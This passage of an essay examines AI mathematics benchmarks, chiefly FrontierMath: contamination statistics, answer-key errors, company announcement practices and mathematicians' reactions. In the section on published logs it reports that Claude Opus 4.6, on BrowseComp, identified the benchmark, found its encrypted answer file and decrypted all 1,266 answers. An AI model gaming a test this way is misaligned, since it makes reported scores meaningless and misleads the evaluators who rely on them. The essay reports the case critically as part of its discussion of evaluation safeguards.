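The obvious check is to compare a model's score on problems its company has seen with its score on a holdout set. Suppose a model solves 60% of 250 seen problems and 50% of 50 problems held out. The standard error of a percentage measures how far chance typically moves it from its long-run value. Here it is about 3.1 points for the seen problems and 7.1 for the others. The standard error of the difference is

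√(0.6 × 0.4 / 250 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.077,

or about 7.7 points. The observed gap of 10 points is only 1.3 standard errors. Even if access made no difference and the two groups were equally hard, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in five. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −5 to +25 points, so the result doesn't clear the company either.

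Most of this uncertainty comes from the small holdout set. Holding out half of the same 300 problems would reduce the standard error to about 5.7 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points, a tester would need about 770 problems, more than twice as many as FrontierMath has, with half of them held out.

FrontierMath's lower tiers closely resemble the invented example. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% on the 53 whose solutions it lacked. That 10-point difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points. The comparison also tests only the effect of having the solutions, because Epoch AI notes that OpenAI has the statements of all 290 problems. An employee could solve a held-out problem or write variants of it, and either would raise the score on both groups.

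Tier 4 allows a cleaner comparison because Epoch AI withheld both the statements and the solutions of 20 problems. Epoch's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* adds a result for GPT-5.2 Pro to those for GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro.

| Model | Solved, of 28 that OpenAI had | Solved, of 20 held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (at least once in two runs) | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
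| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

All three models did better on the problems that OpenAI had not received, and Epoch concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". This is reassuring, but if the two groups were equally hard and access gave no advantage, a difference as big as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur only about 3% of the time. The held-out problems may be easier, which could hide some benefit from access.

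A model from Google or Anthropic could help settle this, because Epoch gave neither group of problems to those companies. If their models also did much better on the held-out problems, the groups would differ in difficulty. But Epoch's posts on these three results give the breakdown only for OpenAI's models. The three rows are also weaker evidence than three separate tests, since successive models tend to solve the same problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that earlier models had collectively solved.

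GPT-6 Astra's score makes the question less important for Tier 4. The model solved 40 of the 41 private problems that remained after the June 2026 revision removed seven. Even if all seven came from the holdout set, 13 held-out problems remained, and Astra missed at most one of them. Access to solutions can therefore explain very little of the score. However, OpenAI's servers had received the problem statements during earlier tests, so the company may already have known them.

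### Evidence from other tests

Much larger tests can detect small effects. The 2024 study that commissioned 1,205 problems to resemble GSM8K's found gaps of up to 8%. With about 1,200 problems in each set and scores near 80%, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so an 8-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Grade-school problems are cheap to write in quantity, but commissioning 1,200 problems that closely resemble those in Tier 4 would cost $9 million at $7,500 each.

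Competitions are another source of unseen problems, because a company cannot have trained on the problems before the organisers reveal them. In the Lean discussion that Ericson and Rute began in January 2025, Joseph Myers preferred the approach of the AI Mathematical Olympiad, whose organisers run the models themselves, without internet access. His second choice was for companies to test their models on International Mathematical Olympiad problems immediately after the human contestants sit them.

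In 2025 Google announced that Gemini Deep Think had solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours, and OpenAI reported a gold-medal performance on the same problems. Because the problems were new, earlier leaks could not have inflated these results, but the companies could still have chosen a favourable version or run to report. One exam is also too small a sample to reveal much about contamination. If a model solves 80% of such problems in the long run, the difference between its scores on two six-problem exams has a standard error of about 23 percentage points. A tester comparing exams from before and after a model's training would have to pool many competitions and allow for some years being harder than others.

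A model's reasoning sometimes shows that it has seen a problem before. 虎嗅网's *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026), a Chinese article on why AI progress has become harder to measure, describes such a case in SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair faults in real software. One task required a parameter with a specific name that was not in the instructions. GPT-5.2 supplied it and wrote in its reasoning that it remembered a similar parameter from a later version of the program. OpenAI then used another AI system to question models about the tasks. OpenAI found signs of memorisation in its own models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini Flash, and stopped reporting scores on the test in February 2026.

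This evidence shows that a company can discover contamination it hadn't intended. Here the company published the finding even though it was against its own interest. Outsiders could not have discovered the contamination from the percentage of tasks solved. Because the evidence is about a public software test, it doesn't show that OpenAI's models memorised FrontierMath.

### Faulty problems behind closed doors

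Keeping problems secret makes leaks less likely, but it also keeps out people who might notice mistakes. FrontierMath turned out to have far more mistakes than its creators had estimated. In an early description of the benchmark, Epoch AI reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. The estimate at the original release was 7%. By October 2025, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious.

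In January 2026 Epoch corrected two problems in Tier 4. Because of an error in the program that marked one of them, five OpenAI model configurations had received no credit for correct answers. The other problem had an error in its statement. Epoch re-ran every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and two of them solved the corrected version. On a 48-problem test, each such error can change a score by about two percentage points, which was more than the difference between some of the leading models.

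The AI-assisted review of May 2026 found many more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that, after humans had checked the findings, Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, and left 338 in the benchmark.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". Correcting them raised scores, perhaps considerably. If models had lost the point on every faulty problem in Tiers 1 to 3, a model that scored 50% on the old version would have solved about 87% of the sound problems. The real effect was probably smaller, since a model can still reach the intended answer to a badly worded question.

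In October 2025, Epoch estimated that repeated attempts by the models of the time would never solve more than 70% of Tiers 1 to 3. Those models had by then solved 57% of the private problems at least once. The later review changed or removed 43% of the problems in these tiers, so only 57% had been free of known errors. These need not be the same problems that the models solved, but errors in the answer key probably explain some of the models' apparent limit.

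The comparisons between seen and held-out problems have the same weakness, because they all used the old version. The review changed or removed 19 of Tier 4's 50 problems. If OpenAI had most of those 19, the faults could explain why its models did worse on the problems it had than on the held-out ones. Epoch could check this by recalculating the old results without the faulty problems.

The faults might also help detect leaks. Suppose the answer key contains a wrong 20-digit number and a model returns the same number. The model may have made the same mistake as the problem's author. But if such matches occurred repeatedly, and mostly on problems whose solutions the company had, memorisation would be the more likely explanation.

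Publication might not have exposed the errors sooner. One of FrontierMath's public sample problems, from a set dated February 2025, had a mistake in its statement that Epoch corrected only in January 2026. Several models had correctly answered the misstated question, and Epoch had marked them wrong. SWE-bench Verified was also public, and people had checked its tasks. 虎嗅网 reports that when OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's tasks that models repeatedly failed, it found substantial faults in 59.4% of them. That sample is bound to have a higher share of faulty tasks than the whole test, because models tend to fail faulty tasks.

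Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* that even tasks written by experts often contain unstated assumptions that human checkers cannot reliably catch. They built an AI system to audit tasks one by one. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* also mentions formatting errors that cause testers to mark correct answers wrong. Such faults can make a weaker model look better than a stronger one, though FrontierMath's fairly stable ranking suggests that its faults lowered most models' scores to a similar degree.

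AI-assisted checking can itself bias scores upward. If reviewers look hardest at problems that strong models fail, they will find many correct answers that were marked wrong but fewer wrong answers that were marked right. Secrecy probably delayed the discovery of FrontierMath's errors, but the larger problem is that it still prevents outsiders from checking the corrected version.

### Which safeguard addresses which failure

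Four common safeguards help with different problems.

| Failure | Holdout set | Third-party run | Published logs | Public release after use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the problems | Detects a large effect | No help | May show recall | Lets outsiders test for recall |
| Training on close variants | Detects a large effect | No help | Little help | Lets outsiders write new variants |
| Choosing versions by score | Detects a large effect | No help | No help | Little help |
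| Reporting only favourable runs | Helps if the company can't score itself | Prevents it if the tester reports every run | Show settings and attempts | Lets others repeat the test |
| Faulty problems | No help | No help | Can expose them | Lets anyone check |

A holdout set is the only safeguard here that measures how much the company gained from having the problems. It should be a large random selection, so that the held-out problems and the shared ones are equally hard. The company must also be unable to test versions of its model on the held-out problems, or it can choose a version that scored well on them by chance, as it can with the shared problems. FrontierMath's holdout sets can reveal a gap of 20 or 30 points between the scores on the two groups, but not a gap of five.

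A company cannot choose its best result when a third party runs the test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports such a test, in which five AI systems attempted the same 68 open Erdős problems with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. Terence Tao had complained in a lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that companies often leave out the cost and the amount of human help. Adamczewski and Bloom argue that controlled tests solve these difficulties but cannot rule out contamination, since part of a solution may already be in the literature.

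Independent testers can also make models look worse than they are. When Epoch ran xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, technical errors affected eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally marked those as failures. It did the same for three Tier 4 problems that Gemini 3 Pro could not complete after at least ten retries. With an open-weight model, a tester can avoid sending the problems to the model's developer. Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through another provider, Fireworks, for data security. A tester can do this with a proprietary model only if the developer lets another company host it.

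Evaluators can read a model's logs to see how it reached its answer. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find an answer after hundreds of searches in 12 languages. According to 虎嗅网, it then worked out which benchmark it was taking, found a copy of the encrypted answers and wrote a program that decrypted all 1,266 of them. Such an answer would have counted as successful research in the final score. Logs of mathematics tests can reveal milder shortcuts. Jay Pantone confirmed that models had validly solved two problems he wrote for Tier 4, but Epoch reports that both solutions used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended.

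Publishing a log also reveals the problem. Epoch AI publishes logs of the benchmarks it runs, but for FrontierMath it directs readers to the logs for the public sample problems. Logs also don't show how the company trained the model or how many versions it discarded before the test.

Releasing the problems publicly after use lets outsiders check both the problems and the marking, but the next test then needs new ones. First Proof, which uses each problem once, also publishes its costs, so readers can see how much computing a score required. In October 2026, First Proof spent $36 on GPT-6 Astra's seven correct answers and $1,888 on ProofCouncil's nine.

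In the same month, Epoch announced Benchmark Reviews, a wider effort to audit AI benchmarks and publish information about their quality (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Outsiders could also audit FrontierMath's Tier 4 if its problems were public, and there is little reason left to protect them. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (量子位, 2026) reported that AI systems had solved every problem in the tier at least once by September. But Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to release the problems.

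## How mathematical results are used to promote models

The kind of mathematical result that AI companies use to promote their models has changed about once a year. OpenAI presented o3 with a benchmark percentage in December 2024, Google and OpenAI reported gold-medal Olympiad performances in July 2025, and OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture. By September 2026, a high score on FrontierMath's top tier no longer distinguished the leading models, and OpenAI had moved on to announcing solutions to open problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* describes mathematics in the earlier years as AI's "safest trophy case", because the problems had known answers.

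An accurate announcement can still be an advertisement. A scientific report also includes the facts readers need to judge the result, even those that may not flatter the company, such as how many attempts failed, what the work cost, how much people helped and who picked the problem.

### Percentages and medals

When OpenAI announced o3's score of 25.2% on unpublished problems, it did not say that it owned the problems, that it had access to most of the solutions, or which problems the model had solved. Viewers could not have known how much to discount the score.

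An Olympiad result is harder to present selectively. The organisers of the International Mathematical Olympiad choose the six problems, and the number is publicly known, so when Google reported that Gemini Deep Think had solved five, it also disclosed that the model had failed to solve one. Google also said that its staff had given the model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints about Olympiad questions. The contest's coordinators marked Google's answers, whereas OpenAI had former medallists mark its model's answers. Google did not give the computing cost or say how many versions of the model it had tried.

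A company can also announce a result long before it publishes its methods. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had helped it reach a silver-medal score, and published the methods more than a year later. Until then, other researchers had little chance of repeating the work.

### The unit-distance result

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled the planar unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős found that a suitably scaled grid gives *n* raised to a power slightly above 1, but the power falls towards 1 as *n* grows. He conjectured that every arrangement has this limitation. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that the model disproved the conjecture by finding an infinite family of arrangements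 with *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number, so the power does not fall towards 1.

OpenAI published a paper with the proof, along with a companion paper by independent mathematicians. According to *an openai model solved famous math* (2026), it also gave several mathematicians early access and published their reactions. Timothy Gowers called the solution "a milestone in AI mathematics". Daniel Litt wrote that it was the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting "in itself, as opposed to as a leading indicator".

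These reactions were useful to OpenAI as endorsements, and OpenAI chose whom to ask, but they were also informed judgements from people with reputations to protect. Litt had complained that many companies work on a problem mainly to say they solved it, so he was not an obvious choice if OpenAI wanted only praise.

The main gap is how OpenAI chose the problem. OpenAI later wrote, in a text that Human Progress reposted, that it had discovered the disproof "while evaluating an unreleased model" and that it tests its models on open research problems during development. The text doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't tell whether the disproof was one success among a few or among thousands. No one outside the company could give the same model the problem again.

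None of this weakens the proof. Anyone with the right training can check from the paper alone that the conjecture is false. But researchers deciding whether to rely on the model in their own work also need to know how often it fails.

### Ten theorems and the next model

In August OpenAI announced ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Each resolved a long-standing problem or made substantial progress on one. This time the company gave a cost of roughly $2,000 for the tokens needed to find the solutions, based on the rates it charges developers for its Sol model. Science Media Centre's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* reports this as the total for all ten, but the programmer Simon Willison interpreted it as the maximum for each problem.

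The figure covers only successful solutions. Willison noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without solving them. A cheap solution is much less impressive if it came with a hundred failures that each cost as much, though a mathematician with one particular problem might still find the price attractive.

The mathematics was unusually easy to check. The model translated every proof into Lean. According to noze, OpenAI listed twelve main results with the name of each formal statement, the file containing it and the axioms it used. A reader could therefore check that Lean had proved the intended theorems by reading twelve statements instead of a 249-page paper. OpenAI also labelled the work "agent-reviewed", which was honest because peer review had not begun.

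The same announcement promoted OpenAI's products, crediting the results to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model" and mentioning a programme that offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to ChatGPT. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) led with the model's results on open problems, listing almost the same fields as the August announcement. OpenAI had used mathematics to create interest in the model before its release and then to help launch it.

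Some admirers took the results as evidence of much wider abilities. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, wrote that everyone would soon be able to use the model "for every problem they face in life, no matter how mundane". The theorems are poor evidence for that prediction, even if they are all true.

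Gary Marcus wrote in *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics* that OpenAI's public communications often seemed "better marketing than they are science". He was also struck by a report from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that a colleague had reproduced half of the results within 24 hours using Claude Fable, a publicly available model. That report makes OpenAI's unreleased model look less exceptional, but it came from a competitor with its own product to promote, and the colleague knew in advance that the problems could be solved. In a fair comparison, both models would have received the same problems before anyone had announced a solution.

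### The commercial incentive to overstate

Daniel Spielman, a Yale professor who helped organise First Proof, told Scientific American in February 2026 that almost all papers about using language models in mathematics come from people at the companies that produce the models (*Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*). "It comes across as a bit of an advertisement," he said.

Company authorship proves little by itself. Pharmaceutical companies publish trials of their own drugs, and readers can learn from those trials if they know the protocol and the failures. But nobody outside an AI company can test its internal models, so only the company can write the paper. The magazine also pointed out that the Olympiad tests and the Erdős problems that AI had recently solved were not controlled experiments. In one case, a proof from the start-up Axiom Math turned out to be a misrepresented literature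 search result.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2 June 2026) is mathematicians' most formal statement of the complaint. It grew out of a conference of about 60 people in Leiden in September 2025, and a working group of 16 drafted it over the next eight months. The International Mathematical Union, the worldwide federation of mathematical societies, endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

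The working group warned policymakers of "a strong commercial incentive" for the technology industry to overstate what its products can do. It objected to companies announcing results in press releases and blog posts, often without a paper, and on "market timelines" that leave mathematicians no time to evaluate the work. It also thought this publicity misleads people by presenting particular mathematical tasks as measures of general reasoning.

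Michael Harris of Columbia University, a member of the group, described "a competition to the death" in The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), in which the main companies use mathematics to attract investment. Jim Portegies, who convened the group, said in Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration* that companies like to suggest a model that can solve mathematical problems can solve everything.

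The companies' incentive to overstate their results is a reason to check them, but it doesn't show that any particular result is overstated. Their recent record on correctness is fairly good. The unit-distance disproof impressed mathematicians who knew the field, and all the August proofs passed verification in Lean. The criticism about missing papers applies much more to the o3 launch than to either of those announcements.

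The criticism about general reasoning is harder to dismiss because a correct proof does not answer it. The working group noted that mathematics suits AI training because computers can check formal proofs, so a company can generate an almost unlimited supply of problems with reliable feedback. Law and medicine have no such checker, so a model's success in mathematics may be a poor guide to its performance in those fields, although some of the skills probably carry over.

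Critics complain that companies announce only their successes. Even when every statement in an announcement is true, this selection can lead readers to greatly overestimate the success rate.

### Advice before a release

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had resolved more than 100 open problems, but it gave no details. Until the papers appeared, nobody outside the company could check the results or build on them, so the announcement could serve only as publicity.

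OpenAI had meanwhile approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board, as AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. The mathematicians and OpenAI agreed that the mathematicians would set up an independent group instead, and they invited others to join. The group, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, introduced itself on 21 September. Its first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release the results. The next day, Hairer wrote that recent releases had combined "abject levels of scholarship" with minimal effort at presentation.

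AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received over 600 replies. On 29 September it published recommendations that it said "a clear plurality" of respondents supported. A plurality may be less than half, and people with strong views were probably more likely to reply. The survey is still better evidence of opinion in the field than the views of nine members alone.

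AGMAI asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, then sets out what a company should do if it continues. If somebody fully understands a proof, they should publish it in the usual way, submit it to a journal and give talks. The detailed rules apply to results that nobody, including the people who prompted the model, yet understands.

For these, the company should search the literature and credit earlier ideas even if its model found them independently. It should produce readable papers, deposit them in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, and formalise the proofs as far as possible. AGMAI also strongly recommends that companies not treat such releases as "marketing vehicles".

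The rules on prompts, costs and failures matter most for telling a report from an advertisement. Readers can see from the prompts how much guidance a person gave, and from the time and cost whether anyone else has the resources to do the same. If the company also reports how many comparable problems its models failed to solve, readers can estimate how likely the next attempt is to succeed.

### What OpenAI published on 6 October

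A week later OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the company had drawn on AGMAI's advice.

The table compares the release with the main recommendations. The number of prompts comes from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The number of formal proofs comes from Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge.

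| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release | Followed? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | OpenAI used an internal model and plans to continue | No |
| Credit earlier work and write readable papers | OpenAI promised better citations and exposition in future releases | In part |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI used its own GitHub repository and is exploring alternatives | No |
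| Name the model | The announcement calls it "an internal frontier model" | No |
| Publish the prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results | For few results |
| Summarise the model's reasoning for each result | Summaries for ten results | For few results |
| Give the time and cost of each result | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing | In part |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Lean proofs for 300 of 719 papers | In part |
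| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 problems attempted | Largely |
| Explain how the company chose the problems | No explanation in the announcement | Not there |
| Support human understanding, with non-profits deciding on the money | OpenAI promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes | Too early to tell |

The most valuable disclosure was the number of problems attempted. It gives a success rate of about 9%, whereas Leech and colleagues cite a rate of 45% from OpenAI's earlier announcement. They also report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, which means the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted. Even 6% is remarkable for open research problems. But a reader who saw only the 372 would have judged the model's reliability very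 differently, and nobody can interpret either percentage without knowing how OpenAI compiled the list.

The cost figure is less informative because it averages only the problems that produced results, not the failures. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing is worth between $100 and $1,000. If OpenAI tried each of the 4,000 problems once and failures cost as much as successes, the whole project would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. That is about $1,100 to $11,000 per problem with a result, nearly eleven times the average OpenAI published.

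An average also hides exceptions. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports OpenAI's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, which suggests very little human help. But OpenAI wrote that it had not used its standard procedure for the most celebrated result, and Leech and colleagues infer that the model needed far more than three hours.

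That result concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis states that their real part is always exactly 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region along each edge of the strip, and these regions narrowed higher up. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Because the relevant zeros are symmetric about 1/2, no zero in the strip has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof excludes zeros from a quarter of the strip. It also implies that the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x*^(7/8).

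The result is excellent publicity for OpenAI, and it is also sound and important. Lean verified the proof, and someone outside the company repeated the check. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the zeta function, so it is unlikely to differ from the intended theorem. The number theorist Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal". Leech and colleagues report that a paper building on the result appeared within days.

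By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 722 papers in the release and repaired 14 others. Signal Desk attributes the withdrawals to a sign error. Mathematicians had had only four days to find mistakes, and more than half of the papers had no Lean proof. One paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other papers in the release, so an error in either would affect it too.

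The release was closer to a scientific report than OpenAI's earlier announcements, mainly because it gave the number of attempts, but it was still partly promotional. OpenAI ended the announcement by saying it was working to release the model and wanted to give scientists "state-of-the-art capabilities". It also presented its consultation with AGMAI as a sign of good practice, much as Hairer had expected. OpenAI linked to the recommendations without mentioning that they begin with a request for companies to stop. The Association for Human Mathematics pointed out this contradiction the next day.

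### The request OpenAI turned down

OpenAI defended the practice, writing that it was important "to continue to evaluate our internal frontier models on mathematics and other sciences" because this speeds up the development of tools for those fields. A company has to test a model before releasing it, and hard mathematics is a reasonable part of such a test. It would also be odd for a company to solve an important problem by accident and not announce it. AGMAI itself wants companies to release significant results as soon as possible.

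OpenAI's reason justifies some testing, but not necessarily on 4,000 open problems. A developer could learn a good deal about a model from a few hundred, or from problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. Using all 4,000 produced more theorems and publicity. It may also have revealed more about the model's strengths in different fields, though OpenAI did not make that argument.

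AGMAI seems to have meant unreleased models when it referred to proprietary ones, because it described them as models that "remain inaccessible to the broader scientific community". Peter Woit, in *A Modest Proposal*, read it that way and called the request "a strong demand". If AGMAI meant every model that outsiders cannot inspect, the request would rule out First Proof and nearly every other test in use.

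On this narrower reading, OpenAI could have complied by releasing the model before trying the open problems, so that everyone else could use it on them too. Mathematicians could then have repeated the successes, looked for failures on problems they chose and written some of the papers themselves, which would have addressed much of Spielman's complaint. OpenAI would have lost its head start on the problems and the chance to announce hundreds of solutions from a model that nobody else could use.

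## Effects on the incentives of research mathematicians

OpenAI's head start on open problems disadvantaged mathematicians who were already working on them. The first person to solve a well-known problem can expect a good publication and perhaps a prize or a job. The problem is also useful while it is unsolved, because doctoral students learn by attempting it and colleagues exchange ideas about it. A company that solves the problem to test a model takes away the reward for being first, and mathematicians disagree about how useful the problem remains for learning and exchanging ideas.

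A mathematician who supplies a problem risks less, since she already has the answer and can usually publish it later. Most of the concern is therefore about open problems, which a company can find in the literature or hear about through gossip.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced that it had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration. Tao (2026) explains in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that it grew out of a week of discussions among them. They object to AI companies' push to solve open problems "as a benchmark", that is, to show what a model can do, and call this "detrimental to the science of mathematics, and to the mathematical community".

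The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to require some new insight, so a solution was a reliable sign that mathematicians understood more than before. Other people then studied the proof, gave talks about it and simplified it, until a graduate student could learn the ideas from a textbook. Solving problems was therefore "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A model can now produce the solution without anyone going through the rest of the process, and the medallists fear that a flood of true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground".

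They also describe how problems help to train people. A supervisor often gives a student a problem mainly to develop her skills, so a machine's answer can't replace the student's attempt. And if mathematicians lose the will to develop and explain ideas that AI has produced, the next generation will never learn those ideas.

In the declaration, the medallists accept that AI could improve and speed up mathematical study, and they call on mathematicians, companies and society to deal with the conflict urgently. They do not ask anyone to withhold problems, stop using AI or stop working with companies, whereas members of the Association for Human Mathematics make specific promises. More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September, according to a response published by Proofs and Prompts. Signing committed them to nothing, so the number shows how widespread the worry is but not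 what the signatories intend to do.

### Replies to the declaration

Timothy Gowers agreed with much of the declaration, including its claim that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the claim that no two positive whole-number cubes add up to another cube. He wrote out the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences, and noticed that the second list went up in equal steps. This didn't lead to a proof, but discovering the pattern himself helped him understand polynomials much better when he later learned about them.

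Gowers declined to sign the declaration mainly because he doesn't accept that understanding is everyone's primary goal. He describes a spectrum between people who solve problems as a means to understanding and people who want to solve problems and need understanding to do it. He counts himself among those the declaration seems to criticize, and he did not want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians that their temperament is "wrong". He also disclosed that OpenAI gives him free and sometimes early access to its models but has never paid him.

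Gowers' objection makes the effect on incentives look worse. If a model solves a problem first, a mathematician who valued the solution only as a proxy for understanding can still pursue that understanding, but one who wanted above all to solve the problem has lost what she wanted. Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and says he only wants to analyse it differently.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argues that mathematicians have repeatedly changed their minds about what counts as understanding, and that they already build on theorems they do not fully understand. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He concedes that AI disrupts a system that gives prizes to the first person to solve a hard problem. But he compares this with finding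 longitude at sea, a problem that once attracted enormous effort and rewards. Satellite navigation has made it trivial, and he says nobody regrets the convenience. Nguyen would also count it as a discovery if celebrated problems turned out to be easy for machines.

The comparison works best for problems whose answers people need. Sailors needed to know where they were, but hardly anyone outside mathematics needs the answers to most open problems, whose value lies largely in what people learn while trying to solve them. Nguyen also calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Cohn (2026) argues instead, in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, that understanding and usefulness are inseparable. He thinks people who lack the relevant understanding cannot work out which question they need to ask, so they still need that understanding even if a machine can answer their questions.

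M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich whose response Proofs and Prompts published beside Nguyen's, thought the medallists had been too lenient with their own profession. Universities judge postdocs by their publication lists, and departments count papers and citations. He found it strange that a profession that had rewarded output for decades was now complaining that machines are so good at producing it. He wished the medallists had used their influence to change those rewards.

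The medallists wrote that students and ideas are the profession's most precious resources and that mathematicians nurture them with great care. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Lior Pachter (2026), who writes about computational biology, compares this claim with the lives of people whose work contributed to the study of fluids and related equations. Juliusz Schauder taught in a high school because antisemitism kept him out of university posts. When the Nazis threatened his life, many mathematicians declined to help him, and the Germans murdered him. Karen Uhlenbeck, later the first woman to win the Abel Prize, was told when she was looking for a job that "people did not hire women". Pachter adds that the mathematics department at Berkeley, where he worked for 18 years, lost an important grant because of poor student mentorship.

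These cases are evidence against the idea that mathematics had healthy incentives until the companies arrived, though they don't show that testing AI on open problems is harmless. Doğan and Pachter agree with the medallists that the companies' aims differ from the stated aims of mathematics, but they think the way mathematicians treat one another also departs from those aims.

### Are good problems running out?

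Terence Tao is concerned that companies are using up good open problems faster than mathematicians can find new ones. Good problems can run short even though there are infinitely many problems. In a thread on Mastodon, Tao (2026) compares this to a country that runs short of drinking water while surrounded by ocean. Anyone can ask for a digit of pi too far along for any computer to reach, but the answer would teach nobody anything. A good problem shows some promise of leading to other questions, and is neither too easy nor hopeless with existing methods.

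Mathematicians used to find promising problems partly by noticing where their methods stopped working. Tao argues that in many areas AI has blurred the difference in difficulty between routine and promising problems, because a model may solve both equally quickly. There must still be a boundary between what models can and cannot solve, but it moves every few months, and companies make it harder to find by not disclosing their failures. As a result, spotting a promising problem is now the scarce skill. Tao warns that even a rumour that somebody is working on one can prompt a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its potential. Mathematicians may then have an incentive to stop sharing research directions, which would reverse centuries of open science.

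A month later OpenAI did disclose that its model had produced no result on more than nine in ten of the problems it tried for its October release. In *Math 2.0*, the slides for a talk that month, Tao (2026) also points out that most frontier problems remain unsolved despite massive spending on computation. This doesn't refute his warning, since the good problems may be among the first to be solved, but it suggests that the stock of problems was not about to run out.

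Whether a field runs out of good problems depends on how many new ones the solutions suggest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has 200 good problems, AI solves 40 a year, and mathematicians find 20 new ones a year. The field will run out in ten years. But if half of the solutions also each suggest a good new problem, the total will stay at 200. Human solutions have often suggested new problems because people studied how they worked. An AI proof can do the same if somebody can read it, and a paper building on OpenAI's result about the zeta function appeared within days.

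AI may also make some problems worth attempting for the first time. Starting from the motion of individual particles, mathematicians have taken years to rigorously derive the equations that physicists use to describe a gas. In *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, Buckmaster (2026) hopes that language models could help with similar derivations for other physical theories. He thinks these derivations would be out of reach by hand.

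Tao has suggested two ways to change what counts as success. One is to label some open problems "analysis-required", presumably so that a bare proof would not settle them. The other, which Tao (2026) posted on 5 September, is for companies to compete to announce a new mathematical insight instead of a solution. Neither would bind a company, but a label could affect how journalists and mathematicians receive a bare proof, which matters to a company that wants publicity. The difficulty with the contest is that companies would need mathematicians to judge it, because a computer can check a proof but not whether an insight is new or deep.

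### The Navier–Stokes dispute

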